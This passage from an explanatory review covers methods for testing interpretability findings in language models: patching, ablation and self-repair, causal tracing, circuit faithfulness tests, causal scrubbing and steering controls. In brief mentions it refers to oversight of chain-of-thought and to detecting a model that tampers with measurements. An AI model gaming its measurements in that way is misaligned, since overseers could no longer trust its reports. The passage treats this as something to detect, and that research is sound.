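Every direction in the residual stream can affect something later in the model, so Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the residual-stream direction that three name-copying heads do not read. The residual-stream direction passes both checks, while the MLP direction fails both. Overfitting doesn't explain the MLP direction's 46.7%, because the test sentences used new names and templates. DAS found a more effective direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is strong evidence that the effect doesn't depend on anything the MLP had learned.

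### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as an ordinary part of how networks represent information.

They also doubt that the MLP direction is a finding at all, since it flipped 4.2% of answers in a model that gets 91.6% right. They point out that a fall in the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would score about 50% on Makelov and colleagues' measure, because it halves the log-odds, but would leave the answer unchanged. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually share a task like this one. Three components that each shifted the log-odds by half would together reliably flip the answer, even if none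 could alone.

A second experiment is more open to criticism. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction for each pair of facts, for example to make GPT-2 XL give Rome as the Eiffel Tower's location. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may work only for the pair it was trained on.

Their most technical objection is to the check itself. They treat A, B and the bypass as one layer of three numbers and test the bypass, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Only the (0, 0.4, 0.2) part of the bypass direction can affect the output. Patching along that part gives 1.8 instead of 5, so only 20% of the effect remains, and the check seems to reject a faithful direction.

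That figure depends on how the vector is scaled. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45, but the patching formula assumes a length of 1. After rescaling, the patch gives 5 and the bypass passes. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it removes the loss.

However, the misleading diagonal also passes the rescaled check if all three numbers count as one component. It fails only if the investigator treats the MLP block as a separate component. Makelov and colleagues accept that their toy example depends on such boundaries, but they argue that the boundaries are justified in real transformers because heads and MLP blocks tend to have different functions.

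They also concede that the layer 8 block might contain two real signals that normally cancel. They find this unlikely because their argument predicts a misleading direction in almost every MLP block between two communicating components, and it would be surprising if all those blocks contained canceling signals. Their reasoning seems right, especially given the result with random weights. Both sides agree that changing the direction changes the output. To learn what produced an answer in the original run, an investigator should give more weight to the patch of the whole block, which moved the output slightly the wrong way.

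### Activations that never occur in normal runs

In the toy network, the patch gave neuron B a value that no input could have given it. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, found that interventions often push activations outside their normal range. Suppose the normal activations of two neurons all lie within a distance of 1 from (0, 0), with one run at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Copying the first neuron's value from the first run into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside that range at a distance of 1.41. Grant and colleagues measured such shifts in real models with three common methods: patching with an average difference between two groups, replacing activations with an SAE's approximation, and DAS.

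Some of these shifts are harmless. If the next layer's weights cancel the change, that layer's output stays the same. Later layers may also use only the sign of a number, in which case changing it from 3 to 0.5 wouldn't affect the behavior, even if it produced a combination of values that never occurs normally. Whether a shift is harmless depends on the claim, since a shift that doesn't change the final answer can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate layer.

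Other shifts activate parts of the network that the behavior doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues give an example with four input numbers and three neurons:

$$n_1 = \text{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$
$$n_2 = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5) \qquad n_3 = \text{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

Suppose the network refuses a request if the three neurons add up to more than 0, and complies otherwise. An investigator subtracts the average activation in complying runs from the average in refusing runs and adds the difference, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each complying run.

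| Run | Input numbers | Neurons | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |
| Refuses | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 |
| Complies | (0, 0, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Complies | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| First complying run, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | (0, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| Second complying run, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | (0.25, 0, 0) | 0.25 |

Both patched runs refuse, but in one of them the refusal comes entirely from neuron 3, which is inactive in every normal run. That run therefore doesn't show how the network normally refuses.

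Grant and colleagues expose the problem by moving the patched activation to the nearest mixture of normal refusing activations, which is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0). The sum there is 0, so the refusal disappears. But this check is too strict. It also cancels the refusal in the other patched run, where the only active neuron is neuron 1, a normal route to refusal. Checking which neurons the patch switched on distinguishes the two cases better.

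A patch can also change behavior that the experiment never tested. Grant and colleagues add a third possible answer to the example. This answer depends on neuron 3 and on a signal from the context, which has to exceed 1.25 in normal runs but only 0.75 when the patch has activated neuron 3. A patch that restores refusals on fifty test prompts could therefore cause a different behavior on a prompt that wasn't tested.

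For methods that train a direction, Grant and colleagues propose a penalty that keeps patched activations close to normal ones. Suppose a patch should make the model process a question as if it came from a doctor and concerned a child. The method averages activations from normal runs where both are true, and penalizes the patched activation $\hat h$ for its distance from that average, $h_{\text{CL}}$:

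$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \hat h - h_{\text{CL}} \rVert^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(\hat h, h_{\text{CL}})$$

In a language model with 7 billion weights, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to the normal range without making the patches less accurate. In an artificial classification task, training with a version of the penalty instead of the usual objective cut the measured gap from 0.032 to 0.007. Accuracy was above 99% either way, and the directions learned with the penalty worked better on groups of classes left out of training.

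This evidence is promising but narrow. The penalty reduces both harmless and harmful shifts, and Grant and colleagues warn that even a small shift can activate a hidden route. Using the penalty also requires knowing which normal runs represent the intended state, which is hard for something like an intention to deceive. Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting how far the patched activations leave the normal range and testing the patch in varied contexts, and this advice applies to any patching study.

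### Components that compensate for a missing one

A model can be using a component even if removing it barely changes the output. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) shows why. It compares two measures of a layer's importance in a Google DeepMind model with 7 billion weights. The direct effect is the amount the layer's own output adds to the logit of the most likely next token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when researchers replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt.

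On 1,209 prompts about facts, the direct effect of an ablation was usually larger than its total effect. One would expect the total effect to be at least as large, because an ablation should also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output.

Later layers were making up for the loss. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention heads in layer 18 on one prompt, those in layer 20 contributed much more. They named this the Hydra effect. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less once the ablation had weakened that token. When middle layers were ablated, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

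Suppose a component adds 5 to the logit of a dangerous dose. In one model, a backup adds 5 only when the component is removed. In another, a later block subtracts whatever the component adds. Removing the component leaves the logit unchanged in both models, even though the component produced the dangerous answer in the first and its contribution never reached the output in the second. To tell these cases apart, an investigator has to measure what the later components contribute before and after the ablation.

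Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same compensation for single attention heads across several model families and on ordinary text. They measured this self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The amount varied so much from token to token that no standard correction would work. On some tokens, the compensation exceeded the head's direct effect, so ablating the head improved the prediction.

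Some of this repair involves no backup component. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division makes everything else count for slightly more. If the right token has a logit of 15, the head adds 0.5, and the ablation raises the scale by 2%, the logit changes by

$$0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$$

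The head would seem to contribute less than half of what it really contributes. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. For one head they examined closely, zero ablation raised the scale on every token where the head mattered most, and substituting activations from other text raised it on 91% of those tokens.

Later layers can also undo a contribution in an ordinary run, so direct effects are not a safe substitute for ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this in five of seven model families. Neighboring layers' contributions had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. When they doubled a layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the next layer often added something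 in the same direction. They note that removing a whole contribution puts the model in a state that never occurs normally, so the response to removal may come from a separate mechanism.

Ablation is still useful despite self-repair, because removing an important component usually has some effect. But McGrath and colleagues warn that the network may compensate best for the more important components. Researchers can account for this by reporting direct and total effects together, repeating the ablation with later components held at their original values, and ablating suspected backups at the same time.

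Self-repair also makes it harder to assign responsibility. If a head produced a harmful answer, but a backup would have produced the same answer without it, the head still caused the answer in that run, even though removing it would not have prevented the harm. Explaining the incident requires knowing about the head, but anyone repairing the model also needs to know about the backup.

### Causal tracing and editing

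A developer who has located a behavior in a model will naturally want to repair the model there. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this works for facts, using causal tracing to locate them.

Causal tracing is a form of denoising. In one example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 as the completion of "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. Researchers then restore the original activations at one token in a few neighboring layers. The score is the share of the lost probability that returns, so a rise to 0.5 would score about 0.54. ROME, a method for editing facts, changes the weights of an MLP block in the early or middle layers because scores were high there.

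Hase and colleagues traced 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, and used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at various layers. If editing works best where the model stores a fact, edits should succeed more often at layers with high tracing scores for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual target, the correlation between tracing score and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing scores raised this to 94.8%.

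These figures somewhat overstate the case against tracing. ROME scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation to explain. But the paper also tested three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left much more for tracing to explain, but adding the tracing results never explained more than another 3.2 percentage points.

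Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where activations carry a fact during a normal run, while editing shows where a change can override that fact. There may be many places where such a change works, because every layer adds to the same residual stream.

Makelov and colleagues found that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit does almost the same thing as an intervention on a single direction. When they removed the part of that direction that cannot affect the output, the intervention stopped working. A ROME edit can therefore work the same way as the diagonal patch in the toy network and succeed in a block that never stored the fact.

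This weakens the case for a common practice, in which researchers trace a behavior to a location in the model, edit the model there, and treat a successful edit as proof that they found the right location. The tracing result may still be correct, but to support it, they would at least have to show that the same edit works less well elsewhere.

### Choosing where to repair unsafe behavior

Localization might still help if it finds the right stage of the computation. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) distinguishes the components that look up a fact from those that later extract it for the answer. Tracing effects on the output can pick out the later components. If a developer edits only those, the fact may remain in the residual stream, and a different prompt could retrieve it. The paper therefore proposes editing the lookup stage. On this view, Hase and colleagues' main measure, the probability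 of the new answer to the original prompt, may not capture the benefit of localization. They found the same pattern with paraphrased prompts, but paraphrasing is a weaker test than a determined attempt to recover the information.

Patching works on activations, while a permanent repair usually changes weights. *Weight Patching* points out that activation patching can find where a signal takes effect, but the weights that create the signal may be elsewhere.

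Researchers also rarely know the true location, and checking one localization method against another shows only that they agree. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing which weights will store certain information before the model learns it. Researchers can then test unlearning methods, which try to remove information from a model, by comparing the weights each method changes with the weights that store the information. The paper also cites a 2025 finding that targeting the weights identified by localization does not explain why unlearning succeeds.

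Tests on unwanted behavior have given mixed results. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) used human corrections to repair failures of AI agents in five model families. For a Qwen model, it compared ordinary fine-tuning on the corrections with fine-tuning restricted to layers 24 to 31, where causal tests had located the failures. The restricted version trained 3.3 million parameters instead of 15 million and did less damage to the model's existing abilities, but it left slightly more of the problem (0.225 against 0.205 on the paper's measure, where lower is better). Steering that switched on only when needed left more of the problem than either, at 0.385.

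That is a reasonable trade-off, but the comparison changes both the number of trained parameters and their location. Training fewer parameters might do less damage regardless of where they are. Results also differed between model families, and neither of two proposed rules correctly predicted when localized editing would work better.

Sometimes the search finds no suitable target. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes seven patching tests to find where a cue in the prompt changes a model's answer. Each test measured how far a patch restored the answer in cases where the cue had changed it, and compared that with the patch's effect in matched controls. The initial scan found promising sites. But when the researchers patched those sites, and when they tested new examples, the patches did worse in the affected cases than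 in the controls. Someone who stopped after the scan might have reported a location and tried a repair there without learning that it failed the later tests.

Even a site that passes such tests may not be a good place for a permanent change. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), patching at selected positions restored refusals of harmful requests fairly selectively. Steering was less selective, and even at the best setting tested, it also made the model refuse 40% of harmless requests. Ciaperoni and colleagues therefore treat patching as evidence that a layer is involved in a harmful change, and require a separate steering test before claiming that developers can use that layer to correct the behavior.

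A fair test of a proposed repair would make the same kind of change, with the same number of trainable weights, at the suspected location and at several others, then compare the results on new prompts, attempts to bring the behavior back, and ordinary tasks. If the other locations do just as well, the repair may still be worth using, but its success is no evidence about where the behavior came from.

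## Testing an explanation against its rivals

After enough patching and ablation, an investigator usually proposes a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections thought to produce the behavior. Good results for one circuit are weak evidence if a different circuit would do just as well. Researchers have therefore developed tests for whole explanations, but have found that many rival explanations can pass the same test.

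### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) proposed the 26-head circuit for the task in which GPT-2 small works out that John gave something to Mary. They measured $F(C)$, the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when only the heads in a circuit *C* run normally and every other head outputs its average over sentences with three unrelated names. They used $F$ in three tests, where *M* is the whole model.

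**Faithfulness** measures whether the circuit does the task as well as the model. The model's score, $F(M)$, was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. All the MLP blocks kept running in both cases, so this figure doesn't show which of them the task needs.

The 87% also doesn't allow for whatever performance is left when every component is ablated. A normalized score subtracts this:

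$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the logit difference between a dangerous dose and a safe one is 4 in the full model, 3 with the circuit alone and 1 with everything ablated. The circuit keeps 75% of the logit difference, but its normalized score is (3 − 1)/(4 − 1), or 0.67. *MechRL* (2026) instead compares whole next-token distributions. On both scores, 1 means a perfect match with the full model and 0 means no better than ablating everything.

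When the score uses logit differences, it can go far above 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit that scored 3.48 and another that scored 0.07. A score of 3.48 is bad because the circuit behaves very differently from the model. It may omit components that suppress the answer.

**Completeness** asks whether the circuit has left anything out. Suppose a model contains two separate chains of components, and either is enough to produce the answer. A circuit with only one chain would be perfectly faithful. But if researchers remove that chain from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model still works. Completeness therefore requires that for every set of heads *K* in the circuit, this gap is small:

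$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

There are too many sets of heads to test them all. When Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads with the same role, the gaps were small. When they searched for the worst sets, the gap rose to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, and the researchers couldn't explain them.

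**Minimality** means that every head belongs in the circuit. When a circuit includes both chains, removing one head changes nothing because the other chain takes over. Researchers may therefore remove some other heads before testing whether a given head matters. All 26 heads passed, each changing the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This standard is lenient because the researchers chose which other heads to remove.

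Wang and colleagues also tried a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push toward the wrong name. It came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the 26-head circuit did, so it was better on faithfulness alone. But removing random sets or classes of heads easily showed that it was incomplete.

### Causal scrubbing

These tests check which components matter, but not what they do. "This head detects a repeated name" and "this head detects any short word" could describe the same circuit. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) tests the description as well, in four steps:

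1. Write the explanation as a small diagram of calculations, and match each calculation to a part of the model.
2. Pick an input. For each matched part, substitute its activation on another random input for which that calculation would have the same result.
3. For parts that the explanation treats as irrelevant, substitute the activation on any random input.
4. Make all the substitutions together, working back from the output, and measure how much of the model's performance survives.

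Suppose the explanation is that component A checks whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. The first number is greater than 3 in both (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so replacing A's activation on one list with its activation on the other should not harm performance. If it does, A must be doing something else.

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. The explanation was that two heads compare the number of opening and closing parentheses, and a third checks the nesting. Two versions that each specified how one of these checks works recovered 88% and 84% of the model's performance, and a version that specified both recovered 72%. More specific explanations allow more substitutions, so they have more chances to fail. A vague explanation can therefore score higher than a detailed one without being more accurate.

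The method also showed that a popular explanation of induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, was incomplete. In a two-layer model, the simple version of the explanation recovered only 35% of performance. The researchers revised it, for example by letting the heads match three consecutive tokens instead of one, and the recovered performance rose to 86%.

Like patching, causal scrubbing can't separate two properties that always occur together in the data. An incomplete explanation can also pass the test. If the explanation ignores components that normally reduce the model's performance, scrambling them may improve performance and mask the drop caused by the explanation's other errors.

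### How much the scores depend on the test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) kept Wang and colleagues' circuit the same and varied how they tested it. They list six choices a researcher has to make, including whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them, what to replace the activations with, and whether to ablate at every token. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each made a different combination of these choices.

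The original test gave a score of 87%. Other reasonable combinations of test settings gave scores from below 0% to well above 100%. Ablating connections instead of heads raised the score, and using activations from another sentence instead of an average generally lowered it. The combination that best matched the circuit as Wang and colleagues described it gave a median score well over 100%.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average before or after calculating percentages. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences and then calculated a percentage. Miller and colleagues calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged, which gave substantially higher scores. Prompts on which the full model has a small logit difference can inflate an average of percentages, as they can with patching scores. Miller and colleagues also found that the circuit matched the model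 well on average but not on many individual prompts.

Some of this variation arises because the tests answer different questions. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer whose algorithm is certain because a compiler built it from a known program. One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as outside the circuit if the test replaces its activation with one from another input, which changes nothing, but as part of the circuit if the test sets the activation to zero, which destroys the position information. An earlier comparison had marked three search methods down for missing this connection. All three found the circuit perfectly once the search used the same kind of ablation as the reference circuit.

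A faithfulness score is therefore hard to interpret without the details of the ablation. Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the ablation to fit the question. They suggest zero ablation for finding the components that make the model predict a name at all, and mean ablation for finding those that determine which of the names it predicts.

The prompts used to find a circuit also affect how well it scores. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used attribution patching to find circuits for the names task on one type of sentence and also tested them on others. One circuit, found on sentences that mention the right name first, scored −0.12 on those sentences and 0.20 on sentences that mention it second. A circuit found on the second type scored 0.12 on that type, lower than the first circuit. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections, and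 larger ones might do better.

### Statistical tests and repeated searches

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed formal hypothesis tests for three criteria: the circuit preserves the model's behavior, the behavior is localized in the circuit, and the circuit contains nothing unnecessary (minimality). They tested six published circuits. Those built into a model by hand met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees. A circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the minimality test. Shi and colleagues removed 20% of the connections from each of two other circuits with little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

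Another test is to repeat the search and see whether it finds the same circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures the overlap between runs with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average overlap was 0.89 for the names task in GPT-2 small and 0.64 for a task about comparing years in Llama-3.2-1B. If each circuit had 100 connections, an overlap of 0.64 would mean that two runs typically shared about 78.

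The error rate of the Llama circuits hardly changed from run to run, averaging 0.22 with a standard deviation of about 0.01. Researchers who checked only the error rate could have concluded that the circuits were stable too.

### Which search methods work best

*MIB* (2025) is a benchmark that compares methods for locating behaviors and variables inside models. Its results support attribution methods, such as attribution patching, and cast doubt on using SAEs to locate a variable that researchers already know the model uses. These results can help researchers choose a method, but a method that does best on a benchmark may still give a wrong answer in a particular case.

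*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) questions whether faithfulness should be used to choose between circuits at all. It ran four automatic search methods and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. The more faithful circuit sometimes did worse on new examples. In one setting with zero ablation, choosing the more faithful circuit in these cases lowered performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. That average covers only the pairs where the more faithful circuit did worse, so it measures the size of the mistakes, not how often they occur.

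The choice of score matters more as researchers automate the search for circuits. *MechRL* trains an agent to find circuits for twelve behaviors, and the agent also found a faithful circuit for a behavior it hadn't seen in training. If such an agent optimizes a score that can rank a worse circuit above a better one, improving the agent will not fix the ranking.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

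Better tests and more data might solve the problems so far. Identifiability is a deeper problem, because several explanations may fit perfectly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every possible circuit.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1, or by looking separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and combining the results.

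Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit in the network on its own, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that matched each neuron's activations. They found an average of about 536 valid interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

They also searched in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for places in the network that could implement them. They tested each place using interchange intervention accuracy. In this test, researchers take the neurons that supposedly hold a variable, replace their activations with those from another input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. They found 159 places with perfect accuracy, including matches for both algorithms.

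These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement, because the same algorithm in a slightly different set of neurons counts as a separate explanation. But the two algorithms do differ, and choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Networks had fewer explanations as they learned more logic gates at once, up to about four, so a model that performs many tasks might also have fewer. But Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They argue that anyone who thinks the problem goes away at larger scales needs to show why.

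### When the explanation does the work

Interchange tests depend on an alignment map, which translates the model's activations into the variables of the proposed algorithm. Distributed alignment search, the method behind the dispute over interpretability illusions, uses linear maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) asked what happens if the map can be as complicated as needed.

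They prove that almost any algorithm can then be matched perfectly to almost any network. They assume that the network solves the task and has enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order. They also assume that different inputs always produce different activations and that, for every possible output, each layer has some activation that leads to it.

The activations still contain all the information in the input, so a powerful enough map can read the input from them, do the algorithm's calculation itself, and write back an activation that produces the desired output. The match then shows what the map can do and gives no evidence about how the network normally reaches its answer.

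Sutter and colleagues trained some of these maps to test whether they can be found from limited data, which the proof that they exist doesn't establish. They used the names task and Pythia language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a complex map, interchange accuracy reached 100% on held-out examples. On a simpler task about whether pairs of numbers match, it exceeded 80% in random networks.

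In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, with 410 million weights, linear maps came close to perfect accuracy only after full training. This is a good reason to prefer simple maps, but it doesn't show that models store everything linearly, and there is evidence that they don't. An investigator who allows only linear maps may therefore miss a real mechanism. Allowing any map can lead the investigator to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't have, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a point in between.

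### The dead salmon test

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has the same problem. Probes, SAEs, circuit searches, alignment maps and some saliency maps have produced plausible findings in networks with random weights.

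The proposed remedy is to run the entire analysis again on randomized networks and see how often they give an equally good result. If *B* is the number of randomized networks, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of randomized networks that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If 3 out of 100 randomized networks match the real one, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty randomized networks are enough to get *p* below 0.05 if none of them matches the real one.

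The paper tries this on probes for BERT. Probes for whether a film review is positive did much better than guessing at every layer, but they were not statistically distinguishable from probes on random networks at any layer. Probes for parts of speech passed this test only in the middle layers. Layers that fail may still contain the information, because much of it is already in the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers. The test separates what the trained layers add from what was already in the input.

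Besides using random weights as a comparison, an investigator can scramble a single block, use a partly trained version of the model, or shuffle the labels. For the medical model, shuffling would mean randomly relabeling which answers were misaligned, then repeating the whole search for the top five heads. This is stricter than Haseeb and Tahir's comparison with random heads, because a search through 368 heads always produces a top five, and repeating it with shuffled labels shows how impressive a top five can look by chance.

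Beating random networks doesn't solve the identifiability problem. In the paper's example, two backup components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Circuits with only A, only B or both all reproduce the model perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both, but doesn't decide between A and B.

Denoising rules out both the circuit with only A and the circuit with only B. When the input is 0, setting A to 1 makes the real model output 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way. In a large model, researchers usually don't know in advance which interventions will distinguish the rival explanations. Until they find some, the paper recommends reporting every explanation that still fits.

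### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want papers to say what would have to be true for their evidence to support their explanation. Economists already do this when they claim that one thing causes another. Under the proposal, a paper would have to:

- say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
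- name the strategy that supports the claim;
- list its assumptions in a numbered section;
- test each core assumption, or say what evidence would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

The assumptions for Wang and colleagues' circuit would be that the circuit includes every route the model uses to do the task, that patching doesn't activate other routes, and that the logit difference captures the behavior.

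Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers, with one person doing the coding. None had a section on these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. None tested whether an assumption was false, though three had a partial check. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without explaining why, and another three partly did so.

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. Again, none had a section dedicated to assumptions, and between 19 and 26 used a score in place of an argument, depending on how the coders' disagreements were resolved. This larger audit is weak evidence because the coders read only abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal whether the main text has such a section. Their agreement on whether papers disclosed assumptions was also low, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26. The ten-paper audit did look at main texts, but Lin and Liu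 chose those papers deliberately, so it can't show how common the problem is.

They also fault Wang and colleagues, slightly unfairly, for not engaging with the possibility of parallel routes. The completeness test addresses that possibility, and Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit failed its hardest version. Still, the proposal would take little effort to follow, and it would help people outside the field. A reader of an incident report can judge the statement "we assume that no other component can produce this behavior" much more easily than a faithfulness score of 0.87.

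### Is a useful explanation good enough?

Some researchers think the search for a single true explanation is a mistake. On the pragmatic view, which Méloux and colleagues set out as one response to their results, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control a model's behavior. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but give identical predictions. Wu and colleagues defended distributed alignment search partly on these pragmatic grounds.

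Buck Shlegeris, who co-wrote *Causal Scrubbing*, said in a later comment on the post that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of any model beyond toy ones, and that doing so is probably infeasible. He argued that researchers should instead judge their methods by how well they perform on practical tasks, such as detecting when a model has tampered with measurements. Redwood Research had stopped working on interpretability partly because of the results from causal scrubbing.

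Wang and colleagues' circuit does fairly well by the pragmatic standard, despite its failures on completeness. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, it should make more mistakes when both names are repeated. To test this, Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before "John gave a bottle of milk to". The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was only 0.4%, so the extra text alone didn't cause the errors. The circuit led to a correct prediction about new sentences, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without it.

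Success on new cases is stronger evidence than a high score on the cases that produced the explanation, but it still needs to be compared with a baseline. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* shares the pragmatic view, but points out that even a test of usefulness can produce false discoveries if nobody checks what a randomized network or a simpler method would achieve.

The practical goals of a safety investigation can also require choosing between rival explanations that predict the same behavior. In the example with A and B, the circuit with only A predicts every output of the unaltered model, but a developer who relied on it to stop a harmful answer would leave B running.

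## Testing what a feature means by steering it

Researchers can find the right component and still misinterpret what it represents. Steering can show that a direction affects a behavior, but researchers need separate tests to show that the direction represents the model's malice, a villain persona or a fear of deletion.

### How researchers find a direction and steer with it

The most established method, according to *Selective Steering* (2026), is a difference of means. Researchers record activations on examples with a property and on examples without it, average each group, and subtract:

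$$d = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_i h_i^{+} - \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_i h_i^{-}$$

To steer the model, they add a multiple of this direction to its activations while it writes:

$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

A positive α pushes the model toward the property and a negative α pushes it away. The direction can also come from an SAE latent.

A difference of means includes everything that differs between the two groups. Suppose the misaligned answers are both more harmful and more sarcastic than the aligned ones. If harm shifts two of the activations by (2, 0) and sarcasm shifts them by (0, 3), the difference of means is (2, 3), with sarcasm contributing more than harm. If steering with this direction leads to worse answers, either part could be responsible.

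The average may also describe few of the examples well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that in the datasets where steering worked worst, the differences for individual examples were typically more than four times as long as their average. The average was short because the differences pointed in such different directions that they mostly canceled out.

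### Controls for a steering experiment

Each of the usual controls addresses a different way in which steering can mislead:

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | Any push this large would have changed the behavior |
| A range of strengths (a dose-response curve) | The result depends on one lucky setting |
| Both adding and subtracting the direction | The direction only disrupts the model |
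| Checks of coherence and general ability | The model got worse at everything |
| New prompts | The effect is limited to the original examples |
| A label fixed before steering | Researchers chose the name to fit the result |

None of these compares the label with other plausible labels. To do that, researchers need to steer with directions for concepts it might be confused with, such as sarcasm.

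Random directions are an easy standard to beat, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular one. They also aren't perfectly neutral controls, since a large random push can alter a model's safety behavior. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested a direction meant to reduce sycophancy in Qwen3-14B. They scaled every direction so that it changed the model's output on neutral text by about the same amount. The sycophancy direction moved their outcome measure by 4.23 on average. None of 320 random directions did as well, and 95% of them scored below 2.35. Random directions drawn only from the eight dimensions in which the activations varied most were harder to beat, with 95% scoring below 3.84.

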